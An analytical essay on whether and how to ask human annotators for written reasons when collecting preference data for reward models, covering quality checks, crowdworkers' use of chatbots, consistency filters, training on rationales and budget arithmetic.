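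The simplest way to write an explanation without paying attention is to reuse a sentence. CoS-E is a public dataset in which crowdworkers explained the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) examined 1,221 of these explanations in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*. They found "Rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] in 119 of them (9.7%), and it seemed to make sense in only one. They suspect that it was a default placeholder. A worker could have pasted it in repeatedly, or the collection software could have supplied it.

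They also sorted all 1,221 explanations by what each one added:

| What the explanation did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added knowledge without giving away the answer | 4.8% | Air can't stay in an object with a hole in it |
| Added knowledge and gave away the answer | 6.7% | Mexico produces a lot of coffee |
| Gave away the answer and added nothing | 44.8% | "discount shop retail shop" |
| Did neither | 43.7% | "This word is most relevant" |

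88% of the explanations added nothing, and about half of those just repeated the answer. For comparison, Sun and colleagues wrote explanations mechanically, by turning each question and its answer into a statement. They then asked people which version, if either, they would use to explain the answer to someone who lacked the background knowledge. People chose neither for 92 of 100 questions, the mechanical version for five, and the crowdworkers' version for three.

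Some of this emptiness comes from the task, since there isn't much to say about why people wait in reception areas. But a later dataset, ECQA, got much better explanations for the same questions. They cover why the right option is right and why the others are wrong, and people preferred them to the mechanical versions for 73 of 100 questions. ECQA's procedure was also more rigorous in general, so explaining the wrong options may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result fits the idea of asking annotators to name a fault in the answer they rejected, which they can't do by repeating their choice.

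A program can easily find identical sentences, but it will miss a template that the annotator rewords each time. A stricter test would be to remove the letters A and B from a reason and ask a reader to match it to one of five pairs. The reader could easily match the sentence about bleach to the carpet question, while "clearer and more helpful" could describe a response in any of the five pairs. However, a reason written by a chatbot that had seen the pair would also pass.

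### How projects use reasons to check quality

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the quality checks for Community Alignment, the large dataset from five countries. Annotators first completed ten training tasks and explained every choice. Auditors graded the explanations from a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. Annotators worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the main phase only if at least 85% of its explanations were of medium or high quality.

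In the main phase, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. The project removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in their reasons, or seemed to be using AI to write them. It also used attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. In total, it removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks, a substantial number for a project with 3,603 participants. However, the published account doesn't separate those who failed on their reasons from those who failed on something else.

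*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) built more of the checking into the form. It asked 599 people to compare actions proposed by AI agents, such as emails that might reveal private information, and to explain every preference. After three pilots with five people each, the researchers added a minimum length for reasons and a warning when answers contradicted each other. They also simplified the instructions and put fewer items in each assignment. A language model scored how specific each reason was. The researchers then reviewed the annotators whose reasons it often flagged, and deleted all the work of those they confirmed to be careless.

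A contradiction warning helps someone like Ben, who clicked the wrong button by accident, but it also helps a careless annotator produce a form that looks consistent. The final reasons are also harder to interpret because, after annotators submitted their judgments, the software showed them an AI-written comparison of what each action disclosed and let them revise everything, including the reason. A specific detail in a revised reason may therefore have come from the comparison. The first version is better evidence that the annotator was reading, so a project with this design should keep both versions.

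Tamber and colleagues also used the reasons in training, by showing them to the model that scored new outputs. A false reason could therefore mislead the model as well as the auditors. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues avoided this risk by using reasons only for auditing. They had 16 experts compare long research reports and write one to three sentences on the main reason for each choice. The lead annotator audited a random 2% of the finished comparisons and every comparison that an expert had marked as low-confidence.

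If a project uses reasons only for auditing and reads 2% of them, the other 98% are useful only for deterring careless work. That may be worthwhile, but asking for reasons on a random sample of choices would have much of the same effect with less writing.

### How often do people get AI to write for them?

The newest evidence suggests that AI use is less common than many researchers feared. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared Prolific records with ChatGPT histories donated by 408 workers. These workers used ChatGPT every week and made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. AI-assisted submissions were rare and highly concentrated, but researchers routinely approved them. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 35% and relied on self-reports or unreliable detection tools.

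People who cheat may be less willing to donate their histories, and the records don't cover other chatbots. But weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than most workers do. If a few people account for most of the AI-written text, finding them will do more good than inspecting every explanation.

How often people use AI to answer surveys seems to depend heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use if people copied text out of the survey and pasted new text in, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. By these signs, 8% of 50 people on Prolific had used AI, compared with 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have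 been working together.

A ten-minute version on Prolific turned up only one suspected AI user among 50 people, so the longer survey apparently didn't drive people to use AI. But Xu and Malkin think that very long surveys with many compulsory open questions would tempt even well-meaning people to use it. Some annotation jobs, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, fit that description better than their survey does.

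*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, so some of the others may have missed them. Six of the 44 had kept the AI-written answers in their data without marking them. Velutharambath and colleagues and Xu and Malkin also cite older studies. In one from 2025, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open questions. Another, from 2023, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used AI for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk.

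### Can anyone tell?

In 2023, Lebrun and colleagues found that people could tell human survey answers from AI-written ones with 76% accuracy, and called automatic detectors "completely unusable". In 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues concluded that reliable detection was still not feasible for free-text answers. Detectors do worse when the text has been paraphrased, the topic is unfamiliar, or a person and a model wrote the text together. Explanations are also short, so detectors have little text to analyze.

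Xu and Malkin had two people judge whether each participant's answers came from AI. Pasting records or participants' admissions supported 80% of the judges' suspicions, but the judges missed 11 of the 46 participants (24%) whom the same evidence had flagged. Xu and Malkin suspect that few participants were trying to avoid detection. Nobody knows for certain who used AI, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been correct judgments.

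When a detector finds no AI-written comments, the result can also be hard to interpret. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) ran a recent detector, Pangram, on 456 comments from Prolific, and it classified all of them as human. If 8% had been AI-written, as in Xu and Malkin's survey, there would have been about 36. The participants may have written every comment themselves, or the detector may have missed some AI-written ones. Including a few comments known to be AI-generated would have helped to show which.

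Speed is also a poor guide to whether someone used AI. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign of it. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no evidence that the suspected users were faster. Copying text between windows takes time, and some people may have left the survey open while doing something else.

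Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, but it helped little. They estimated that at least 27.5% of people still used AI. There were no keystroke records for 13.7%, which suggests they had tampered with the page, though this group may overlap with the first. Useless answers came from 29.4%, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. It seems better to allow pasting and record it, as long as the project tells annotators about the recording.

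An annotator's habits are also much easier to recognise from many explanations than from one. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to identify which of four annotators had written an explanation. It was right 57% of the time when given one explanation and 96% when given the average of 50. Developers could use this to notice when an annotator's style suddenly changes, perhaps because a chatbot or another person has taken over. However, the same researchers trained language models to imitate individual annotators, so a steady style doesn't prove that the annotator wrote the explanations.

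Annotators with weak English may also be more likely to be falsely accused of inattention. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment were in languages other than English, but annotators had to write their reasons in English so that managers could audit them. An Italian annotator who had read every answer carefully might well ask a chatbot to translate her reason. The project would then have had grounds to remove her, and many such removals would leave fewer people with weak English in the dataset. Letting annotators write in their own language and translating the reasons afterwards would avoid this problem.

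### Why good writing proves so little

A specific reason is evidence of care only if careful annotators write specific reasons more often than careless ones do. Suppose 10% of annotators are careless. Before chatbots, perhaps 90% of careful annotators and 10% of careless ones wrote specific reasons. Careless annotators would have written about 1% of the specific reasons and half of the vague ones, so an auditor could have learned a lot about who was careless by reading the reasons.

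If 85% of the careless annotators use a chatbot to write something specific, the careless group produces 9.5% of the specific reasons, which is almost the same as its share of the workforce. A vague reason also becomes much weaker evidence of carelessness, because only 14% of vague reasons now come from careless annotators and the rest come from careful ones who happened to write a poor sentence.

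Checks on length and detail may even favour AI-written answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the typical suspected AI answer had 31 words and covered four themes, while the typical answer from everyone else had 12 words and covered one. A 20-word minimum would accept the first and reject the second, and a model that scores reasons for specificity would probably give the first a higher score.

Only 67% of the people who submitted the longer answers passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Current chatbots could answer that question easily, so these people had probably used AI only for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. An annotator who did the same would submit a careless preference with an excellent explanation, and the preference is the part that trains the reward model.

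### Other ways to check attention

Several checks look at the choices instead of the writing. Each catches some kinds of carelessness and misses others:

| Annotator | Attention test | Same pair again | Same pair, sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Fails half the time | Contradicts herself half the time | Contradicts herself half the time |
| Always clicks left | Fails half the time | Never contradicts herself | Always contradicts herself |
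| Always picks the longer answer | Fails when the irrelevant answer is longer | Never contradicts herself | Never contradicts herself |
| Reads, but has no real preference | Passes | Often contradicts herself | Often contradicts herself |
| Asks a chatbot to choose | Passes | Usually consistent | Usually consistent |

If a project already repeats pairs, swapping the two answers' sides on the repeat adds no work and exposes people who always click left, who would otherwise look perfectly consistent. To catch people who always choose the longer answer, a project needs pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better. Long runs of the same choice can also reveal some fixed habits, but only when compared with a suitable baseline.

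Annotators can easily pass an attention test by skimming, since one answer is about something else, or by luck. Community Alignment's tests had one relevant answer among four, so someone clicking at random would pass a quarter of them. The tests made up 9.4% of training tasks, or about one in the ten that each person had to complete, and the project removed people only after two failures. Many random clickers could not have failed twice in training because they saw fewer than two tests.

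Some checks are meant to catch software that fills in forms by itself. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which 98% of people on Prolific passed an attention check based on a video, compared with 17% of AI agents. Agents will probably get better at this, and the check doesn't catch a person who watches the video and then pastes in a chatbot's explanation. Asking respondents whether they are AI may help for now, because in Xu and Malkin's own tests, agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer.

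Minimum time limits work best when they reject only judgments made too quickly for the annotator to have read the material. Lv and colleagues advised their experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair of reports and collected a new judgment if someone took less than three minutes, which is too short to read two long reports. A stricter limit would also catch people who have become faster through practice, and a careless annotator could still get past it by leaving the page open.

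Comparisons with known answers test what developers care about most, but each annotator sees few of them. In Lv and colleagues' project, these comparisons made up 5% of the work. Each of the 16 experts judged roughly 940 pairs, so they would have seen about 47 known ones. The rule was to pause and retrain anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 80% within a window of 50 items. If the window included ordinary pairs, it would have contained only two or three known ones, and a single mistake would have put an expert below 80%. The known pairs also came from the set used in training, so some experts may have remembered the answers.

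Repeated comparisons don't require a known answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats in a project of 10,000 judgments add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They say a project needs 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person reliably, which takes 300 to 400 judgments at a 5% repeat rate. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, which would have given about three repeats, so this method suits long-term contractors much better than large crowds.

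### How many careful people would a check remove?

Suppose a project has 1,000 annotators, of whom 100 click at random and 900 are careful. Everyone judges 20 pairs twice. Random clickers will repeat their first choice half the time, and careful annotators 68% of the time, the rate found in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

The project flags anyone who makes the same choice on fewer than 12 of the 20 pairs. By the binomial distribution, this catches 75% of random clickers but also flags 15.7% of careful annotators, or about 141 people:

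$$\text{share of flagged annotators who are careless} = \frac{75}{75 + 141} = 35\%$$

Nearly two-thirds of the people the project removes would have been doing the job properly. The same rule works much better where carelessness is common. If 84% of annotators were clicking at random, about 96% of those the rule flagged would be doing so. The same check can therefore give very different results in two projects, even if it is equally accurate in both.

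Choosing clearer pairs helps more than adjusting the threshold. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time on pairs where one answer is obviously better, the project can flag anyone who is consistent on fewer than 16 out of 20. This rule flags 99 of the 100 random clickers and only two or three careful people. It misses annotators who read just enough to get the obvious pairs right and guess on the rest, but using close pairs to catch them will also penalize people who are honestly unsure.

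### Does filtering remove noise or minority views?

A consistency filter can change what a dataset teaches a model, as Ghafouri and colleagues showed with PluriHarms, a dataset of 0-to-100 ratings of how harmful prompts are. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator on each theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from random groups of the annotator's ratings}}$$

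A ratio of 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes. The researchers then simulated a project that draws five annotators for each prompt and takes a majority vote on whether it is harmful. Filtering out the annotators with high ratios reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average, so most of the change probably went in one direction. But not every reversal reflects a difference in views or care, because with only five votes, the verdict on a borderline prompt can easily change from one draw to the next. Using only the more consistent annotators reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones reversed it on 11.

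Carelessness could explain part of the 13-point gap. Random ratings average 50, so on prompts that careful people rate at 80, someone who clicks at random will look lenient. But the less consistent annotators may also include people who sincerely consider fewer prompts harmful. Demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the filter doesn't seem to remove any particular social group, though it could still remove a point of view that some people in every group hold.

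The ratio may also penalise careful judgment. Suppose a theme contains two mild prompts and two dangerous ones. Ana rates them 90, 90, 95 and 95, while Ben rates them 20, 30, 90 and 95. If their ratings vary equally across the whole dataset, Ana gets a much lower ratio and looks more consistent, but she may have been straightlining, and Ben may have paid more attention to the differences between the prompts.

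Ghafouri and colleagues' comparison of equivalent prompts is more convincing. When the same annotator rated two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. An annotator's point of view can't easily explain such differences, and inattention may not fully explain them either, since Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

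A project that filters annotators should therefore rely on repeated or equivalent items, not on how much someone's ratings vary within a topic. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting annotators in this way produces a better reward model. Before deleting anyone's work, a developer can measure the flagged annotators' agreement with each other using kappa, which will be near zero if they clicked at random. If it is well above zero, and they aren't just following a rule such as choosing the longer answer, they probably share an opinion that the filter would remove.

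## How should a fixed budget be divided between explanations and more comparisons?

An explanation may be useful as training text even if it is weak evidence that the annotator was paying attention. It could teach a reward model to look for faults, such as advice to use bleach on wool, that the model would otherwise have to infer from many separate choices. But annotators' time is limited. If a comparison takes five minutes and a written reason takes one, a project that collects 10,000 reasons has time for 2,000 fewer comparisons.

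### Do models learn from written reasons?

Early results looked promising, but a language model had written the reasons. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, trained chatbots directly on preferences, without a reward model, and also trained them to predict a reason for each preference:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\text{gap}) - \gamma \log P(\text{reason} \mid \text{prompt, answers, preference})$$

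The gap measures how far training has shifted the chatbot towards the preferred answer, and γ sets how much the reasons count. On one dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary training needed about 9,000 comparisons before the chatbot beat its starting version 60% of the time, while training with reasons needed about 3,000.

The model that wrote the reasons was told which answer won, so the gain can't have come from anything the annotators knew and didn't record. The experiment shows that reasons can be useful training data, but it is also an argument against paying people for reasons that a model could infer.

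When Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each one belonged to a different pair, the resulting chatbot won less than 1% of its contests against the one trained on the original reasons. But chatbots learned faster from general remarks about clarity or conciseness than from detailed ones. A vague reason such as "A is clearer and more helpful" may therefore be acceptable training text if it is true, even though it is almost no evidence that the annotator read carefully.

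Reasons written by people did less well in an early test. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a large language model to write an annotator's justification and then name the better answer. It was right 88.1% of the time on a standard benchmark, compared with 90.0% when trained only to name the better answer. A conventional reward model, which only outputs a score, reached 92.7%. The training set had fewer than 7,000 pairs, and the researchers warn that more data or more structured justifications might change the result. But for the much larger HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked every annotator for a written justification and still trained their conventional reward models on the preference scores alone.

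Newer methods train generative reward models, which write a critique of both answers before choosing one, and use human reasons to grade the critiques. Because there are only two possible choices, such a model is often right for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, judged by its overlap with human annotators' critiques. In their method, a correct choice gets one point, plus a bonus if the critique shares enough of its main arguments with the human one. A wrong choice gets nothing. The bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper's own figure for the second average is higher, but it leaves out one benchmark.) *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter scheme that multiplies the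 score for the choice by the score for the critique, so a correct choice gets nothing if none of its reasons match the human ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, get more out of the same kind of text. They train one model to list up to five points that a good critique of a given pair should make, using lists that a stronger model had derived from human critiques. Another model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique under review. With *m* matched points, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, the critique's score is:

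$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose the list for the carpet question has four points. An annotator mentions the bleach and A's safe advice, omits A's lack of detail, and wrongly calls B's numbered steps muddled. The critique scores 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57, so the annotator earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 1.29 points if their choice is correct.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 had human critiques:

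| Training method | Comparisons used | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitate the human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward correct choices only | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Multiply reason and choice scores | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| Add a bonus for matching reasons | 60,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| *EnGRICH* | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The Alibaba team's bonus made almost no difference here, so its earlier gain may not be reliable. *EnGRICH* gained about three points over labels alone, though part of that may have come from other components, such as the stronger model and a procedure for retrying pairs the reward model keeps getting wrong. But Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping every label. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques, and some of the gain appeared with only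 a few thousand.

None of these experiments gave the label-only models extra comparisons to match the cost of the explanations. The table includes a similar comparison, though not by design. The multiplying method works only on pairs with human reasons, so it used a fifth of the data, and it still came close to ordinary training on all of it. Li and colleagues did not train a label-only model on the same 12,000 pairs, so it is unclear whether each explanation was as useful as four more comparisons or the other 48,000 pairs simply added little.

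A developer who wants explanations as training text probably doesn't need one for every pair. *GRAM-R² (2025)* describes a model that learned from about 40,500 explained examples and then wrote reasons for a million labelled pairs. Developers may need some such way to cover the pairs that people haven't explained. When the Alibaba team gave the bonus only on pairs with human critiques, the result was worse than ignoring the critiques. The team attributes this to inconsistent rewards, and fixed it by training another model to predict the bonus on the remaining pairs.

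Human explanations are harder to replace when the aim is to build a model that gives feedback. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues trained one model on annotators' written feedback and another on their edits. Together, the two models raised a chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 85.0 to 92.7. Some of the improvement came from generating many drafts and revisions, but the first model could not have been trained without the written feedback.

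### Can a developer infer the reasons from the choices?

Ana's preference for short answers should show up in her choices if she makes enough of them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, automated this kind of inference. Their method has three steps:

1. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complex data with a few active features, then learns 32 recurring differences between answers. A typical pair has about four of them.
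2. A language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis".
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

In Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbot answers, answers that refused a request won 31 points less often. Across datasets, the features had about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained for comparison.

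They also checked the features against 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment, which the method had not used. At least one of a pair's active features matched the annotator's stated reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. A mismatch could mean that the method missed the reason or that the annotator explained it poorly.

This approach costs much less than asking for thousands of reasons when the goal is to learn what a group of annotators generally favours. It can also save money before annotation begins, because the first two steps need no labels. If a developer wants to learn about tone and finds that none of the features concern it, the developer needs different pairs, because neither choices nor explanations can reveal a preference about tone when the answers don't differ in tone.

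The method is much weaker on facts. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to capture whether it is true. The method would probably detect that annotators like numbered steps, but not that one of the steps is wrong. The features are also only correlated with the annotators' choices, so if kind answers in a dataset also tend to contain examples, the regression may attribute the preference to the wrong quality. A few hundred explanations could help to check the most important features. Beyond that, money for explanations seems best spent on factual and specialist material.

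### How much is a more accurate label worth?

If writing a reason makes annotators more accurate, the gain has to outweigh the comparisons they would otherwise have made. Information theory gives a rough exchange rate. When a label is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, it carries:

$$I(p) = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Here *H* is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain the right answer remains once the label is known. A label that is always right carries one bit, and one chosen by coin flip carries none. At 70% accuracy a label carries 0.119 bits, and at 75% it carries 0.189, which is 59% more. A reason that produces this improvement is worth collecting if it adds less than 59% to the labeling time.

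| Accuracy without a reason | Bits per label | Extra time worth paying for 1 more point | For 5 more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 21% | 127% |
| 70% | 0.119 | 11% | 59% |
| 80% | 0.278 | 7% | 40% |
| 90% | 0.531 | 6% | 34% |

When annotators' accuracy is near 50%, the information in a label grows roughly with the square of the accuracy's distance from 50%. Going from 20 to 25 points above chance therefore multiplies the information by about (25/20)², or 1.56. Small gains in accuracy give the largest proportional increase in information on hard material, where annotators do little better than chance.

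The length of the original task matters just as much. CH-Wang and colleagues' highlighting and reasons added 9% to the time for long answers, so at 70% accuracy, a gain of less than one point would make up for it. If giving a reason doubles the time on a one-minute comparison, accuracy has to rise from 70% to about 78% to make up for the extra time. If the copied excerpts caused the whole rise from 65% to 80% in that experiment, they would justify spending more than four times as long on each comparison. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, explaining didn't improve accuracy, so by this measure any time spent on it was wasted.

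Developers can also buy accuracy by having several people judge the same pair. If each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

That is better than 75%, but it costs three times as much as a single label. The majority verdict carries 0.247 bits, while three labels on three different pairs carry 0.356 in total. Majority voting loses information because it treats a unanimous verdict and a two-to-one split alike. For training, new pairs are usually a better use of the budget, and they also cover more topics, which the formula doesn't account for. Repeated judgments make more sense for a test set, where every label needs to be right.

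### What if annotators share the same mistake?

The calculation fails when errors are not independent. Suppose annotators get 80% of ordinary pairs right, but one pair in five has a fault deep in the longer answer, like the bleach, and only 30% of annotators choose correctly on those pairs. Overall accuracy is 70%. If giving a reason makes people read further, so that 55% choose correctly on the pairs with hidden faults, and nothing else changes, overall accuracy rises to 75%.

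| Labels | Ordinary pairs | Hidden faults | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, no reason | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Majority of three, no reason | 90% | 22% | 76% |
| Majority of a very large number, no reason | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| One, with a reason | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| Majority of three, with a reason | 90% | 57% | 83% |
| Majority of a very large number, with a reason | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When annotators don't give reasons, extra votes make the result worse on the pairs where a mistake would ruin the carpet, because accuracy on those pairs is below 50%. Collecting more comparisons similarly trains a reward model to prefer the longer, faulty answers more strongly. A modest improvement that raises accuracy on these pairs above 50% is therefore worth far more than the formula implies.

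The same five-point rise could also be worth much less. If reasons raised accuracy on ordinary pairs from 80% to 86% but did nothing for the hidden faults, overall accuracy would again be 75%, but no number of extra labels would teach the reward model about the bleach. Asking for reasons can even introduce a shared mistake, for instance if it leads annotators to favour facts they can count over warmth. Developers should therefore measure accuracy separately on the kinds of pairs where they suspect a common error.

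### Asking for reasons on a sample

A project can save time by giving each annotator only some of the extra questions, as in a split questionnaire. To estimate the missing answers, Zhang and colleagues represent each person and each question by a few hidden numbers, then multiply the matching numbers and add the results. If Ana scores 2 for strictness and 1 for preference for brevity, and a question about padding has weights of 0.5 and 3 on those traits, her predicted answer is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 4.

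Such predictions could fill in missing ratings by criterion, since an annotator who is strict about accuracy is probably strict about sources too. They can't supply missing written reasons, but many uses of reasons require only overall patterns. Suppose a project makes 10,000 comparisons and 20% of choices depend mainly on length. With reasons for a random 1,000 comparisons, the estimate of that share has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Collecting reasons for all 10,000 would reduce the margin to 0.8 points but take another 150 hours of writing.

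A few hundred reasons are enough to find most problems with the instructions. If 1% of comparisons expose an ambiguous rule, a random sample of 300 reasons has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Someone also has to read every reason, which is another argument against collecting 10,000. Community Alignment asked for reasons on 28% of choices in its main phase, far more than needed to find problems with the instructions.

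It seems more useful to ask for an explanation when an annotator contradicts a confident prediction by the reward model than when the model is uncertain. The annotator has either made a mistake or noticed something the model missed. The pairs on which the model is least certain will include many on which nobody has a real preference, so annotators may invent their reasons. Zhang and colleagues also point out that choosing the most uncertain cases, a common strategy, ignores how much an answer would improve a model's other predictions.

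The software could ask for an explanation after 20% of surprising choices and 5% of the rest, to keep annotators from learning to give the expected answer. To estimate how common a reason is overall, the developer then has to correct for the uneven sampling by counting each reason from the surprising group five times and each of the others 20 times.

### Does higher pay buy better reasons?

At $28 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs $2.33, and a reason that takes one minute to give costs another $0.47. If a project asks for the reason but still pays $2.33 per comparison, annotators' hourly pay falls to $23.33. They can restore it only by spending less time on each comparison, so an experiment that doesn't pay for the extra minute partly measures the effect of a pay cut.

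The evidence that paying above that level improves judgments is weak. Kutlu and colleagues' pilot paid double for ratings with excerpts, but no condition paid more for the same task, so the effect of higher pay can't be separated from the effect of asking for excerpts. Beck and colleagues' accuracy bonus had no clear effect, but it averaged only 7.5 pence per person, about 4% of the basic fee.

A bonus for accuracy on hidden comparisons with known answers seems more sensible than one for good explanations, because an annotator who hasn't read the responses can use a chatbot to earn an explanation bonus. The accuracy target should allow for honest mistakes, since workers in Hata and colleagues' experiment tended to leave when a single mistake could put their pay at risk.

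### Matching the request to the purpose

| Purpose | What to ask for | How often | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better labels | The worst fault in the rejected answer, before the final choice | Every pair of the kinds where a pilot shows a gain | The gain no longer repays the time |
| Auditing | One sentence, after the software has saved the choice | A random 5% to 10% | Auditors can't read them all |
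| Training text | A specific critique of both answers, from people who know the subject | A few thousand pairs to begin with | More critiques don't improve accuracy on new pairs |
| Finding unclear instructions | The rule the annotator applied, and any doubt about it | About 300 choices in the first batch, and again after each change | New reasons stop turning up new problems |

The percentages are judgments based on the arithmetic above, and no experiment has compared these allocations. One explanation can sometimes serve two purposes, but a long critique written for training is an expensive way to audit an annotator. Recording the choice before the annotator explains it keeps the explanation from distorting judgments of taste. On factual questions, though, explaining can improve the labels only if annotators can then change their choice.

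### A pilot that tests the request

A developer can replace these assumed accuracies with measured ones by randomising when annotators must give a reason. Suppose 50 annotators, paid by the hour, work on 250 pairs for which experts have agreed on the better answer. Each annotator judges 25 pairs with a required reason and 25 without, in two blocks whose order is random. Each pair receives ten judgments, five in each condition.

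The number of judgments needed in each condition to detect a rise from 70% to 75% is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. Fifty people making 25 judgments in each condition supply exactly 1,250.

If each annotator worked in only one condition, the pilot would need many more people, because differences between annotators would add noise to the comparison. With 50 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's results, it would need 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many judgments, or about 87 annotators in each condition. Having everyone work in both conditions avoids most of this increase, but annotators who have just written 25 reasons may keep reading more carefully in the other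 block. Comparing only the first blocks would give a rough check for this effect, using half the data.

Accuracy and time are the main outcomes. The developer should also record:

- accuracy on pairs with a hidden factual fault, separately from the rest
- how often annotators choose "much better", skip a pair or pick the longer answer
- how many people quit in each block, and how hard they found it
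- whether annotators repeat their choices.

To measure consistency, each person could judge ten of the pairs again at the end, five from each block, with the sides swapped and no reason required. That gives 250 repeats per condition, enough to detect a rise in consistency from 68% to about 79% but not a much smaller rise.

Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time in 5 minutes without a reason, and 74% of the time in 6.2 minutes with one. Asking for reasons then raises their output by 18%, from 1.42 to 1.68 bits an hour. Accuracy has to rise by 2.2 percentage points to make up for the extra time. The measured gain of 4 points is above that, but its margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the true gain could easily be too small. A pilot this size can show whether reasons are worth the time only if the gain is large or close to zero.

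The pilot would also take about 280 hours of annotators' time, not counting the experts' work. An 18% improvement is worth about 1,800 hours to a project with 10,000 hours of annotation ahead, which easily justifies the pilot. With only 1,000 hours ahead, the same improvement is worth 180 hours, less than the pilot would take. A project that small would do better to skip the pilot, spend about 2% of its time asking for a reason after a random tenth of choices, and spend nearly all the rest on comparisons.
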